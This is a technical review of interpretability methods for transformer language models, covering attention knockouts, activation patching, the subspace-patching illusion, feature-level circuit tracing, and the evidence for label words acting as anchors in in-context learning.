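The vector at "Iron Man" holds many facts, but only one answers the prompt. In GPT-2, the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject position. For 68.2 per cent of the prompts, however, it ranked first in what the attention heads added to the last position in at least one layer. That share fell to 30.2 per cent when the last position could not attend to the subject. Geva and colleagues conclude that recall has three stages. The early layers enrich the last subject token with facts, the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching fact from the subject.

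The last subject token resembles an anchor because information collects there and later moves to other positions. But much of that information comes from the model's feed-forward weights, not from other tokens, so a map of attention into that position would miss most of it.

Later work best supports the claim that the last token draws on the subject in the late-middle layers. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, adapted the method to Mamba models, which carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of using softmax attention. On 672 facts that every model got right, blocking the last token's access to the subject in those layers lowered the answer's probability in both Mamba versions and in GPT-2. The relation words mattered in early layers of GPT-2 but in late layers of the Mamba models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers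 Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the enrichment stage also differs in Qwen models, where early attention layers contribute more at the last subject token than feed-forward layers do.

### Recent uses and their controls

A fall in accuracy after a knockout could just mean that the knockout damaged the model generally. A good study therefore also blocks connections that shouldn't matter, for comparison, and checks that unrelated abilities are intact.

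Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, ran both kinds of test on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters and two-way attention that chooses among several options in a single run. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description of when it applies. The model calculates each option's score at a marker token placed in front of that option. To see whether names or descriptions decide the answer, they paired every name with another option's description. In a sample of 320 questions, a version they had fine-tuned followed the misplaced name 66.9 per cent of the time.

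Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 lowered this rate to 16.2 per cent. With the names back in place, accuracy was 90.0 per cent under the knockout and 90.3 per cent without it, so the model could still answer the questions. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options changed the rate by at most 5.9 percentage points in any four-layer window. Khan and colleagues also chose which components to study using two types of question and tested them on two others, where the rate fell from 75.0 to 19.4 per cent. Blocking attention to the descriptions on these questions raised it to 90.6 per cent.

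They also compared these effects with the attention weights. Across 13 overlapping windows of layers, the average weight from markers to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of the knockout. Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between a head's weight on the names and the effect of removing that head was 0.01. One could therefore have used the weights to find roughly the right layers, but not to pick heads. They had also written down predictions in advance, and nine of the 12 they could score were wrong, including the prediction that the names would matter in the first third of the network.

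Information can also take a detour through text. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, questions about one image in the presence of five irrelevant ones. They collected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly with the relevant image alone but not with all six. In layers 9 to 17, they blocked different routes out of the irrelevant images:

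| Connections blocked | Failures repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| From irrelevant images to every other token | 56% | 5% |
| From irrelevant images to text tokens | 47% | 5% |
| From irrelevant images to the final position only | 3% | 2% |
| From all earlier tokens to image tokens | 10% | 57% |

Most of the repairable interference thus passed through text tokens before it reached the final position. Huynh and colleagues selected questions that the model had got wrong, so almost any disturbance might repair a few, but 47 per cent is far more than the direct route's 3 per cent. The last row shows an existing method for keeping images apart. Its mask also cuts the relevant image off from everything before it, which probably explains some of the damage and means the comparison isn't like for like.

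For single heads, a natural control is to repeat the knockout on randomly chosen heads. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, studied questions such as whether a festival should prefer a Chinese speaker for a talk on feng shui. They measured how much more a model favoured one of the people over "either" when the related identity was among the choices. Blocking attention from that identity to the cultural item in two or three heads per model weakened the preference by 9 to 23 per cent in eight models. None of 400 random selections of heads from the same layers had as large an effect.

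Blocking the unrelated identity, a control that was expected to have no effect, strengthened the preference by 5 to 6 per cent in the four instruction-tuned models. Since the block comes before the softmax, the freed attention goes to other tokens, which may partly explain the increase.

### Why a null result is weak evidence

A knockout with no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the connection, because the model may get the same information another way. In the Laya results, the name and the description point to the same option on ordinary questions, so the model can lose either and still answer correctly. Blocking the names on these questions lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, and someone who had tested only them might have decided that names hardly matter.

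Information can also reach the answer position indirectly, through tokens in between. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) placed the question either before or after an image, then blocked the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. With the question after the image, accuracy on 250 yes/no items fell by 5.6 points. With the question before the image, it rose by 0.4 points, about the same change as from blocking a random stretch of text. They take this to mean that the answer position makes no direct use of a question placed before the image.

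When the question comes before the image, its content can still reach the answer indirectly through the image tokens, as Abhinandan and colleagues point out. Every image token can attend to the question, and they found that the image vectors shifted towards concepts in it. Blocking the image in these prompts lowered the score by 9.6 points, and some of the information this removed may have been about the question.

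The timing of a block matters for the same reason. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to the image while Qwen2.5-VL-32B was producing its answer, but left the states it had already computed unchanged. When the model answered a counting question with only a number, accuracy didn't fall. Accuracy fell when they blocked attention to the image from the positions of the question, which suggests that the needed information had moved to those positions before the answer began. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, blocking attention to the image during the answer lowered accuracy. Osaka and colleagues add that an unchanged average can hide some answers that improved and others that got worse.

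Later parts of a model can also make up for a missing earlier part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They measured a layer's direct effect by applying the output head to the layer's output and recording how much it adds to the score of the most likely token. They measured its total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recording how much that score falls. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement also deprives later layers of information.

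This happened because later layers changed their output. In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then added much more to the top token's score than before. Later feed-forward parts, which had been lowering that score, lowered it less. Such changes can hide a layer's contribution. For example, one attention layer might add 2 to the score of "France", a later one might add 1, and a feed-forward part might subtract 1, for a total of 2. If the first layer is removed, the later layer might add 2 and the feed-forward part subtract only 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The score would then fall by 0.5, a quarter of what the removed layer contributed.

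Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so might teach it to cope without them, doesn't explain the repair, because this model was trained without it. The experiments replaced whole layers, so they don't show how often repair follows the loss of a few attention connections, but the mechanism doesn't seem to require replacing a whole layer.

Finally, blocking a connection puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, which can distort results in either direction. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token in Mamba-1 from drawing on itself in the last nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They do not explain this result. It may be a product of the disturbance, since it is hard to think of an ordinary function for a connection whose removal has this effect.

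### Activation patching

Activation patching keeps the model closer to its normal range because it inserts a state that the model produced on a different prompt. It can also test what a route carries. Suppose we run "Rome is the capital of" and save the vector at "capital" after layer 10. We then run "Paris is the capital of" and put the saved vector in the same place. The word "capital" is the same in both prompts, so if the answer changes from "France" to "Italy", the vector must have held information about the city.

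Researchers often express the result as the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch recovers:

restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term measures the model's preference for the correct answer. "Clean" refers to the run that supplies the state, and "corrupted" to the run that receives it. A value of 1 means the copied state was enough to restore the whole preference, and 0 means it had no effect. Knockout instead tests whether the model can do without a connection.

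Khan and colleagues used patching to check their knockouts. They copied states from runs with the names in their proper places into runs with misplaced names. On the question types they had used for selection, copying the marker vectors restored 4 per cent of the preference at layer 8, 41 per cent at layer 15 and 90 per cent at layer 16. Copying the vectors at the names restored 90 per cent at layer 15, but only 17 per cent at layer 20. By then information about the wrong names had moved to the markers, so correcting it at the names came too late. Patching and knockouts therefore show the information moving in the same layers.

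One can also patch a single path instead of a whole vector. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, did this with pairs of prompts such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Language models often give the same answer to both. To find out what happens when they don't, the researchers calculated what a group of tokens G contributes to the attention output at position i:

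c = Σₕ Σⱼ∈G aᵢⱼf(xⱼ)

The outer sum is over heads, and f(xⱼ) is again the value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. They subtracted this contribution from the attention output and added the corresponding one from the other prompt. Then they measured how far the model's preference between its original and alternative answers moved back toward its value without the negation.

In Gemma 3-12B, over 1,540 pairs, patching the direct path from the negation to the final token shifted the preference by 1.3 per cent. Patching the path from the negation to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", shifted it by 15.1 per cent in layers 8 to 11. Patching the path from those words to the final token shifted it by 21.9 per cent in layers 22 to 25, as did patching the path from the prompt's remaining words. The prompts differ only in the negation, so any change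 in what "the capital of" contributes must come from it. The negation had changed the answer in these cases, but knocking out only its direct path to the final token would probably have looked like a null result.

The percentages come from separate interventions, and the paths can interact, so summing them does not give a complete account. Yoon and colleagues say the results support an indirect route but do not identify a unique circuit. The largest single shift is only about a fifth of the total.

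### Tracking objects in boxes

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) show how much a series of patches can reveal about one task. In a typical prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model must say what Box R contains after the items in Boxes R and S are swapped. The correct answer is the sock.

A model could solve this by updating its record of all the boxes right after the swap. It could also keep the original pairs, store the swap separately, and apply it only when asked about a box. The researchers describe the second possibility with numbers that link each box to its object: R and the rabbit have 0, S and the sock have 1, and T and the toy have 2. To answer a question about R, the model starts with 0, changes it to 1 because of the swap, and retrieves the object that still has 1, the sock.

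They first patched whole vectors between prompts that differed in a single item. In the later layers of Gemma 2 9B, information about the sock went straight from the word "sock" to the final position without passing through the boxes. One would expect it to pass through the boxes if the model had rebuilt the pairs after the swap. Copying the vector at the full stop after the swap instruction affected only the box in the original question. Copying the vector at the final colon, where the answer begins, had a stronger effect and worked for questions about all three boxes. Both results suggest that the model works out most of the swap when it retrieves the answer.

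Oh and Demberg next looked for the attention heads involved by patching paths between them. When they kept a set of 38 of the model's 672 heads and replaced the output of the others with its average, the model gave the right object 89 per cent of the time. The full model scored 100 per cent, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34 per cent, about what guessing among three objects would give.

Some of these heads seemed to select where to look for the object. To test this, the researchers kept the heads' value vectors unchanged and copied in only their attention weights from a prompt in which the answer was in the first pair. The score of "rabbit", the object in the first pair of the original prompt, rose by 6.79. As a control, they copied weights from a prompt with different objects but the same boxes and swap. The score of that prompt's answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore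 passed on a location, not the object itself.

The last test concerned how the heads find the location. If the query holds the number of the wanted pair and the keys hold the number of each pair in the text, the head can match them. Oh and Demberg averaged the queries for each number over 100 prompts and used the difference between two averages to shift a query from one number to the other. They did the same for keys. Shifting either should move attention to the wrong pair, but shifting both should bring it back, since the numbers match again. The table shows the change in the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the wrong pair and attention to the right one:

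| Shift applied | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.17 |
| Query | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 0.98 |

The result for Gemma 2 9B is what matching predicts. A change of 2.66 makes the ratio about 14 times as large, and shifting both the query and the keys cancels it. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifting the query had no more effect than a random change, and shifting both did not cancel the effect of the keys. Gemma 3 12B showed the expected pattern, but with a query effect of only 0.26. All four models the researchers tested seem to retrieve the object late, but the detailed matching account has good support in only one of them. The task is also very simple, with a single swap and one-token objects, and the researchers note that their circuit may leave out backup components.

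### An illusion in patching

The query and key experiment changed only part of a vector's content. Researchers often do this because a whole vector carries many kinds of information. They look for a direction, or a small set of directions called a subspace, that holds the information they want to test, and copy only that part. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output in the expected way even when the model doesn't normally use that subspace for the task.

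Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for prompts about Paris and −1 for prompts about Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both cities, but later layers would turn a negative value into a higher score for "Italy". The vector is then (1, 0) for Paris and (−1, 0) for Rome, so copying the whole Rome vector into the Paris run does not change the output.

Now suppose a researcher patches only the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The Paris vector has a component of 1/√2 along it, and the Rome vector has −1/√2. Replacing the Paris component with the Rome component subtracts (1, 1) from the Paris vector and gives (0, −1). The second number is now negative, so the model answers "Italy". The patch combined the first number, which varies with the city but has no effect on the answer, with the second, which affects the answer but never varied. Makelov and colleagues call the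 second part a dormant pathway. The changed answer could mislead the researcher into thinking that the model stores the city along this direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can also cover explanations that anyone would consider good. They attribute the cases seen in practice to how the researchers trained and evaluated their subspaces, though they credit the original paper with advancing the field. Makelov and colleagues claim only that it takes further evidence to show that a subspace is the right one, not that patching subspaces is unsound in general.

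So the dispute is mainly about how often the illusion happens and what to call it. The arithmetic above isn't in doubt, and it suggests that a result is suspect if patching a subspace changes the answer but patching the whole vector does not. The risk is greatest when an optimiser searches for the direction that best changes the output, because it may find one that uses a dormant pathway. Yoon and colleagues used such a search to find a subspace for the choice between answers of the same kind. They compared it with random subspaces, with the whole vector and with everything outside the subspace. The average differences of Oh and Demberg are less at risk, because a number that doesn't vary between prompts adds nothing to the average difference. In the example, that difference is (−2, 0), and adding it to the Paris vector has no effect.

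### Why a position attends to a token

Even a well-tested connection from "of" to "Paris" doesn't explain why the head gave "Paris" so much weight or which part of the vector at "Paris" it copied. Some of the patching experiments separate these two questions. In the negation study, for example, Yoon and colleagues found that words such as "Spain" contributed differently mainly because the final position gave them different weights, not because their value vectors had changed.

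Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, goes further by breaking vectors into features. A feature is a direction that tends to be active for something recognisable, such as capital cities. Researchers find features by training a second network to reproduce part of the model's computation with only a few features active at a time. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph. Most of its nodes are active features, and its edges show how much each feature raised or lowered another. An edge might run from a "Paris" feature at the first position to a "France" feature at the last.

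The original method treats the attention weights as fixed so that these effects stay simple enough to add together. As a result, the graph can show what moved along a connection, but not why the connection was strong. Ferrando and Voita's information-flow routes have the same limitation.

Later work fills it by applying the features to the attention score itself. If the vector at "of" is approximately a sum of features uₐ and the vector at "Paris" a sum of features w_b, the score is a sum over pairs:

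q·k / √d ≈ Σₐ Σ_b (W_Q uₐ)·(W_K w_b) / √d

A head's query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine its attention scores, which can be split into contributions from pairs of features. For example, a score of 3 between "of" and "Paris" might consist of 2.4 from the pair "a country comes next" and "capital city", 0.9 from "preposition" and "proper noun", and −0.3 from all other pairs. That would suggest that the head matches a city with an upcoming country. If most of the score came instead from a feature that marks the first token of any text, "of" would attend just as strongly to any other word in that position. A knockout could give the same result in both cases. The head's value and output matrices show which features of "Paris" it copies to "of".

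This explains the score, but the weight also depends on the other scores. A score of 3 gives "Paris" a weight of 0.73 because the other scores are 0 or 1. If "capital" also had a score of 3, the weight on "Paris" would drop to 0.45, even though none of the feature pairs for "Paris" had changed.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has extended Anthropic's method with "complete replacement models", which make the attention layers interpretable as well as the feed-forward layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes these models, and anyone can generate their graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Each graph describes a replacement that imitates the original model imperfectly, so a feature pair that seems to explain an attention score is a hypothesis. One way to test it is to change those features in the original model and see whether the attention score changes,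 much as Oh and Demberg did with queries and keys.

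## Do label words in a prompt act as anchors?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A prompt for classifying film reviews might contain two solved examples, called demonstrations, and a new review:

> Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: Negative
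>
> Review: The whole cast is a delight. Sentiment:

A good next token is "Positive". The prediction depends only on the vector at the last colon, so any information the model uses from the demonstrations must reach that position through attention. Wang and colleagues' anchor hypothesis is that this information travels mainly through the label words, here "Positive" and "Negative", which gather it in the shallow layers and pass it to the last position in the deep layers.

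### Three averages of saliency

The hypothesis came from the saliency scores I(i, j) described earlier, for connections from position j to position i. Let p₁ to p_C be the positions of the C label words and q the last position. Three averages then summarise each layer:

S_wp = mean of I(pₖ, j) over every label word pₖ and every position j before it

S_pq = mean of I(q, pₖ) over every label word pₖ

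S_ww = mean of I(i, j) over all other pairs with j before i

S_wp measures flow into the label words, S_pq measures flow from them to the last position, and S_ww is the baseline.

Wang and colleagues computed these scores in GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They used four classification datasets: film reviews (SST-2, two labels), question types (TREC, six), news topics (AGNews, four) and emotions in short dialogues (EmoC, four). Each prompt had one demonstration per class, and the results are averages over 1,000 test examples and five random seeds. On all four datasets, S_wp was high and S_pq low in the shallow layers, while S_pq dominated in the deep layers. Both were usually above S_ww. Prompts with two demonstrations per class gave similar curves.

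Some of this pattern would appear in any transformer. The output head uses only the last layer's vector at q, so a connection into any other position in that layer can't affect the answer, and its saliency is exactly zero. S_wp must therefore fall to zero by the last layer, whatever role the label words play.

The baseline has a similar problem. In a 30-token prompt with labels at positions 10 and 20, S_pq averages 2 connections, S_wp averages 28, and S_ww averages 405, only 27 of which lead to the last position. If every earlier token had the same influence on the last position in the last layer, S_pq would still be 15 times S_ww. A fairer baseline for S_pq would be the flow from non-label words to the last position. The curves are a good reason to form the hypothesis but weak evidence for it.

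### Isolating the label words

To test the shallow stage, Wang and colleagues zeroed the attention weights from each label word to all earlier words in either the first five or the last five layers of GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J. They measured how often the model still chose the same label (label loyalty) and how much its five most likely next words overlapped with the original five (word loyalty).

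Isolating the label words in the first five layers lowered both measures much more than isolating randomly chosen other words. In the last five layers, isolation made almost no difference. The comparison with random words is more informative than the comparison between early and late layers. Information that a label word gathers in the last five layers has at most four layers left to reach the last position, so we would expect a small effect there even if label words had no special role.

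Isolation removes the format of the task as well as the content of the demonstrations, because a label word that can't attend to earlier text has no information about having followed "Sentiment:". In one news example, the five most likely next tokens were originally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After isolation, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". "World" was still the most likely label, but it was no longer in the top five. Some of the drop in loyalty may therefore come from losing the format rather than the content of the demonstrations.

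### Does attention to a label supply the answer?

For the deep stage, Wang and colleagues added up the attention from the last position to each label word over all the heads in a layer. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well these sums predict which label the model will output. Here the AUC is roughly the chance that a label gets more attention in a case where the model chooses it than in one where it doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the four datasets, the AUC came close to 0.8 in the deep layers of both models.

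That is a fairly strong correlation, but it doesn't show that attention to "Positive" produced the answer "Positive". The vector at the last colon might already favour "Positive" because of the word "delight", and such a vector might also match the key at the label "Positive". The attention would then be a by-product of a prediction the model had already made. Ruling this out requires intervening on the connections from the labels to the last position, which the original study doesn't do.

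### Re-weighting, compression and diagnosis

Wang and colleagues also built three applications on the hypothesis and count their success as further support for it.

The most striking is anchor re-weighting. It multiplies the attention from the last position to label i by a learned factor:

Â(q, pᵢ) = exp(βᵢ) · A(q, pᵢ)

A βᵢ of 0.7, for example, raises a weight of 0.2 to 0.4. Each head in each layer has its own βᵢ for each label, so a task with two labels has 2,400 learned values in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. The method trains these values on four extra labelled examples per class. This raised GPT2-XL's mean accuracy from 51.9 to 68.6 per cent. Putting the extra examples in the prompt instead lowered mean accuracy to 46.9 per cent.

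The method's derivation suggests that the gain may have little to do with anchors. Wang and colleagues show that the log-ratio of the attention to two labels is a linear function of the query, as in a logistic regression without an intercept. The factor βᵢ supplies the intercept, which shifts the balance between labels by the same amount for every review. Correcting a model's bias toward certain labels is called calibration, and researchers already knew that it improves in-context learning. The gains were largest where the original accuracy left the most room for such a correction. On the emotion dataset, accuracy rose from 15.4 to 41.6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four labels. On question types, it rose only from 57.6 to 60.9 per cent. A useful control would train a single bias per label at the output and leave attention unchanged.

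Compression is a better test. Under a causal mask, the vectors at the label words don't depend on the new review, so a program can compute them once, store them and discard the rest of the demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues kept the label vectors alone, the method failed, and the model favoured common words such as "the". They then also kept the vectors of the formatting tokens, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The accuracies below are averages over the four datasets:

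| Kept from the demonstrations | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Vectors of labels and formatting | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Vectors of formatting and random words, best of 20 draws | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Vectors of formatting and random words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Only the text of labels and formatting | 38.8% | 40.8% |

The last row matters most because it has the same words, but their vectors hold nothing from the demonstrations. GPT-J's accuracy there is 15 points lower than with the stored vectors, so the label and formatting positions do gather useful information. It is harder to say how much of that information is at the labels, since the best of the 20 random draws comes within 3.3 points of the labels in GPT-J. The speed-up was between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and larger for longer demonstrations.

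In *Implicit In-context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) later reran the compression on Llama2-7b, mostly with five demonstrations per class, and found a bigger loss. On the same four datasets, their figures average 83.2 per cent with full demonstrations and 75.9 per cent with compressed ones, a loss of 7.3 points compared with 1.2 in GPT-J. Over all nine of their datasets, accuracy was 58.1 per cent without demonstrations, 68.3 with compressed ones and 76.4 with full ones, so compression kept a little over half of the benefit. The results varied a lot by task, from no loss on question types to a loss of almost all the benefit on film reviews with five grades of sentiment. The original models' accuracy with full demonstrations was low, which left less room for a loss.

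The last application is predicting which classes the model will confuse. If two label words have similar keys, the final position will tend to give them similar attention, so the model should confuse the two classes. For the six question types, Wang and colleagues measured the distances between keys in GPT2-XL along the directions in which the queries vary most. The closest pair was "description" and "entity", which the model confused most often. The distances also predicted confusion reasonably well for two other pairs involving "abbreviation". They compared the 15 pairs by eye on two heat maps and don't give a correlation coefficient.

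### Where the model represents the text

The token before a label also matters. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024) compared vectors at different tokens, mainly in Llama 3 70B, with sentence embeddings from a separate model. The vector at the token just before the label, such as the colon after "Sentiment", matched the embeddings best, while the vectors at the label words matched them poorly.

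Attention heads then copied content from the colon to the label word. Nearly as many heads did this when the label was wrong, and similar copying occurred between other neighbouring tokens. The model therefore seems to gather content from the preceding text everywhere. Label words differ from other tokens in that the last position later draws on them.

The same study then cut these connections in Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy with four demonstrations was 68.6 per cent:

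| Connections cut in all layers | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| From demonstration texts to the colons after them | −30.6 |
| From those colons to the label words | −3.4 |
| From label words to the last position | −10.2 |
| *For comparison: no demonstrations* | −17.9 |

Cutting off the labels lowered the score by 10.2 points, while cutting equal numbers of random connections lowered it by at most 1.6. This is the intervention test that the deep stage needed, and it supports the claim that the last position draws on the labels. But removing the demonstrations lowered the score by 17.9 points, so a good part of their benefit arrives by other routes. One route the study identifies runs directly between the colons, since each colon after the first already holds the result of an earlier round of the same task.

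The 3.4-point drop for the gathering step is only weak evidence against the shallow stage. This cut still lets the label words attend to the review text directly, so it probably understates how much they gather. The 30.6-point drop in the top row is also hard to interpret. It is larger than the drop from having no demonstrations at all, so the cut must do some damage beyond removing what the examples provide.

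Another possibility is that the model needs the labels for little more than the names of the classes. Cho, Inoue and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors that Llama 3 70B computed for 256 labelled texts. Using only the first 34 of the model's 80 layers, the classifier was 84 per cent accurate, while the full model's answers were 66 per cent accurate. The class of a review could thus often be identified from the vectors well before the output, even when the model gave the wrong label.

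### What a label position holds

Gao and Gao (2026) give the most detailed account so far in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B using labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The model can learn which label goes with which class only from the prompt. They score each answer by its margin, which is the correct label's log-probability minus the wrong label's. A margin of 1 means the correct label is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one.

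In one experiment, swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reversed the correct answer. Copying only the value vectors at the label words from the swapped prompt into the original, in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B's 36, produced 86 per cent of the change in margin. A second experiment kept the labels but replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that "foo" now followed a complaint. This lowered the margin by 2.87, and copying only the keys at the label words in the same layers lowered it by 2.35. Using a new sentence of the same class instead changed the margin by 0.08.

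A label position holds the name of the label, which later heads copy through its value vector, and the class of the preceding sentence, which they match through its key. When the model reaches the new sentence, about 90 heads in the upper layers compare its class with these keys and copy the names of the matching labels. This is narrower than the original idea that labels collect the "semantic information" of a demonstration. The position may store other information about the sentence, but only the class had much effect on the answer.

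The match is an ordinary softmax, so simple arithmetic describes it fairly well. Suppose n of N labels follow sentences of the right class, and each of these scores L higher than the other labels. If R stands for the combined pull of every other token, the share of a head's attention on the matching labels is:

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R)

With 12 demonstrations, L = 2 and R = 20, the formula gives six matching labels 63 per cent of the attention and two matching labels 33 per cent. When fitted to each head, it came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B, but it failed when Gao and Gao moved to 18 demonstrations. One head gave six matching labels a total of 0.18 of its attention and nine a total of 0.19, so the extra labels mostly shared a fixed amount of attention. This may be one reason adding demonstrations eventually stops helping.

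In two newer models, label words gather information about the class mainly in the middle layers rather than the shallow ones. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that write the class into the label position are in layers 10 to 23. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying the keys and values of the first seven layers from the changed prompt had almost no effect, while copying those of the two middle groups of seven layers produced most of the effect. Wang and colleagues saw large effects from isolating labels in just the first five layers of much older models. Neither study shows whether those models gather information earlier or whether early isolation disrupted the format more than the content.

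Gao and Gao's results also make the correlation between attention and output weaker evidence for anchoring. About two dozen heads in Qwen3-4B lower the score of the most recent label, and removing them nearly tripled the margin. Summing attention over all heads doesn't distinguish heads that promote a label from heads that suppress it.

### When the labels mean something

Gao and Gao found that when labels are meaningless, accuracy depends mostly on whether a label is repeated. The models predicted the correct label about 20 per cent of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six. When no label repeats, many upper-layer heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful from the labels. The effect is much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B than in Qwen3-4B.

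Most of the original experiments used one demonstration per class, with ordinary words like "Positive" as labels. A model can often choose such a label because it fits the review, without learning anything from the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues report that GPT2-XL and GPT-J did no better than chance when the labels were unrelated to the classes, so they tested LLaMA-33B on film reviews labelled "A" and "B", with eight demonstrations per class. It reached 83.0 per cent accuracy, and the isolation test and attention correlation gave results similar to those in the earlier experiments. This is the original study's best evidence that labels carry information learned from the prompt, although it covers only one model and one dataset.

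Gao and Gao separated the influence of the demonstrations from that of the label words' meanings by swapping the labels, so that sentences about animals were labeled "food" and vice versa. In Qwen3-4B, the margin was 5.40 with the natural labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87, is the part that follows the demonstrations, and half the difference, 2.52, is the part that follows the words' meanings. The part that follows meaning mostly does not pass through the heads that read from the labels, so with natural labels the anchor route accounts for only about half of this model's preference for the correct answer.

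### Task vectors

Other work places the result of in-context learning at the end of the prompt. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel and colleagues (2023) gave a model demonstrations such as "France → Paris" and saved the vector at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. They then inserted it at the arrow of a new prompt with a query but no demonstrations. If the model still performs the task, this one vector must have carried enough information about the task.

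Pythia 12B named the next letter of the alphabet correctly 15 per cent of the time without demonstrations, 76 per cent with ordinary demonstrations and 96 per cent with the task vector. The task vector did worse than ordinary demonstrations at naming capital cities (58 per cent against 82) and the previous letter (24 per cent against 42).

Task vectors may be compatible with the anchor account, even though the new prompt has no label words for the last position to draw on. The model computed the vector on a prompt that did have label words, and the vector may well have got its content from them. Task vectors show that a single position can hold a usable summary of the task, and label anchors are a proposed explanation of how the information gets there. In their related work section, Gao and Gao credit two earlier studies with finding that label words carry task information locally, which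 would make each label a partial task vector.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) brings the two accounts closer by conjecturing that a task vector acts like a single representative demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. If so, task vectors should do worse on tasks that one example can't convey. The comparison by Li, Xu and colleagues gives this mixed support. Over nine datasets, task vectors averaged 66.2 per cent, slightly below the 68.3 for label compression. They were far behind on emotions in dialogue (44.6 against 59.1) but ahead on a dataset with 14 topics (89.5 against 81.4), where a single example might be expected to help least. The topic names may be clear enough on their own, since the model got 72.0 per cent on that dataset without any demonstrations.

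"Gathering" may also misdescribe what happens at the last position. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the entropy of the vectors at the last colon, a measure of how much they vary, across 262,144 sentiment prompts. It was lower when the prompts had more demonstrations. They conclude that in-context learning works partly by removing information irrelevant to the task. This is compatible with label words acting as anchors, since a vector can take a label name from the demonstrations and still lose most of the detail of the new review.

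### Larger models and open-ended text

The idea that models retrieve answers from label positions has held up in newer and somewhat larger models. Gao and Gao found heads that read from the labels in every Qwen3 base model they tested, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The part of the margin that follows the demonstrations grew from 1.07 to 3.90, while the part that follows word meaning grew from 1.10 to 2.85. When they kept the outputs of 189 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads at the last position and replaced the rest, almost all of the part that follows the demonstrations remained. Keeping a random set of the same size preserved none of it. In the instruction-tuned version, the original 189 heads preserved 79 per cent. These tests did not alter the label positions, so they confirm that models retrieve information from the labels, but not that the labels first gather it from the demonstrations.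 For models above 8 billion parameters, the evidence is mostly measurements, such as those on Llama 3 70B, rather than interventions.

Similar retrieval may occur in multiple-choice questions. Li, Huang and colleagues studied questions about short passages, treating the option that Qwen3-4B chose as the counterpart of a label word. Flow from that option to the last position dominated the deep layers for all three types of question. In the shallow layers, flow from the evidence to the option was high only for questions about causes, so the gathering stage was less consistent. The averages were slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones (0.494 against 0.469 on questions about causes). Strong flow from an option is therefore associated with the model choosing it, whether or not it is correct. As with S_pq, the baseline is an average over all remaining connections, which inflates the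 contrast in the deep layers.

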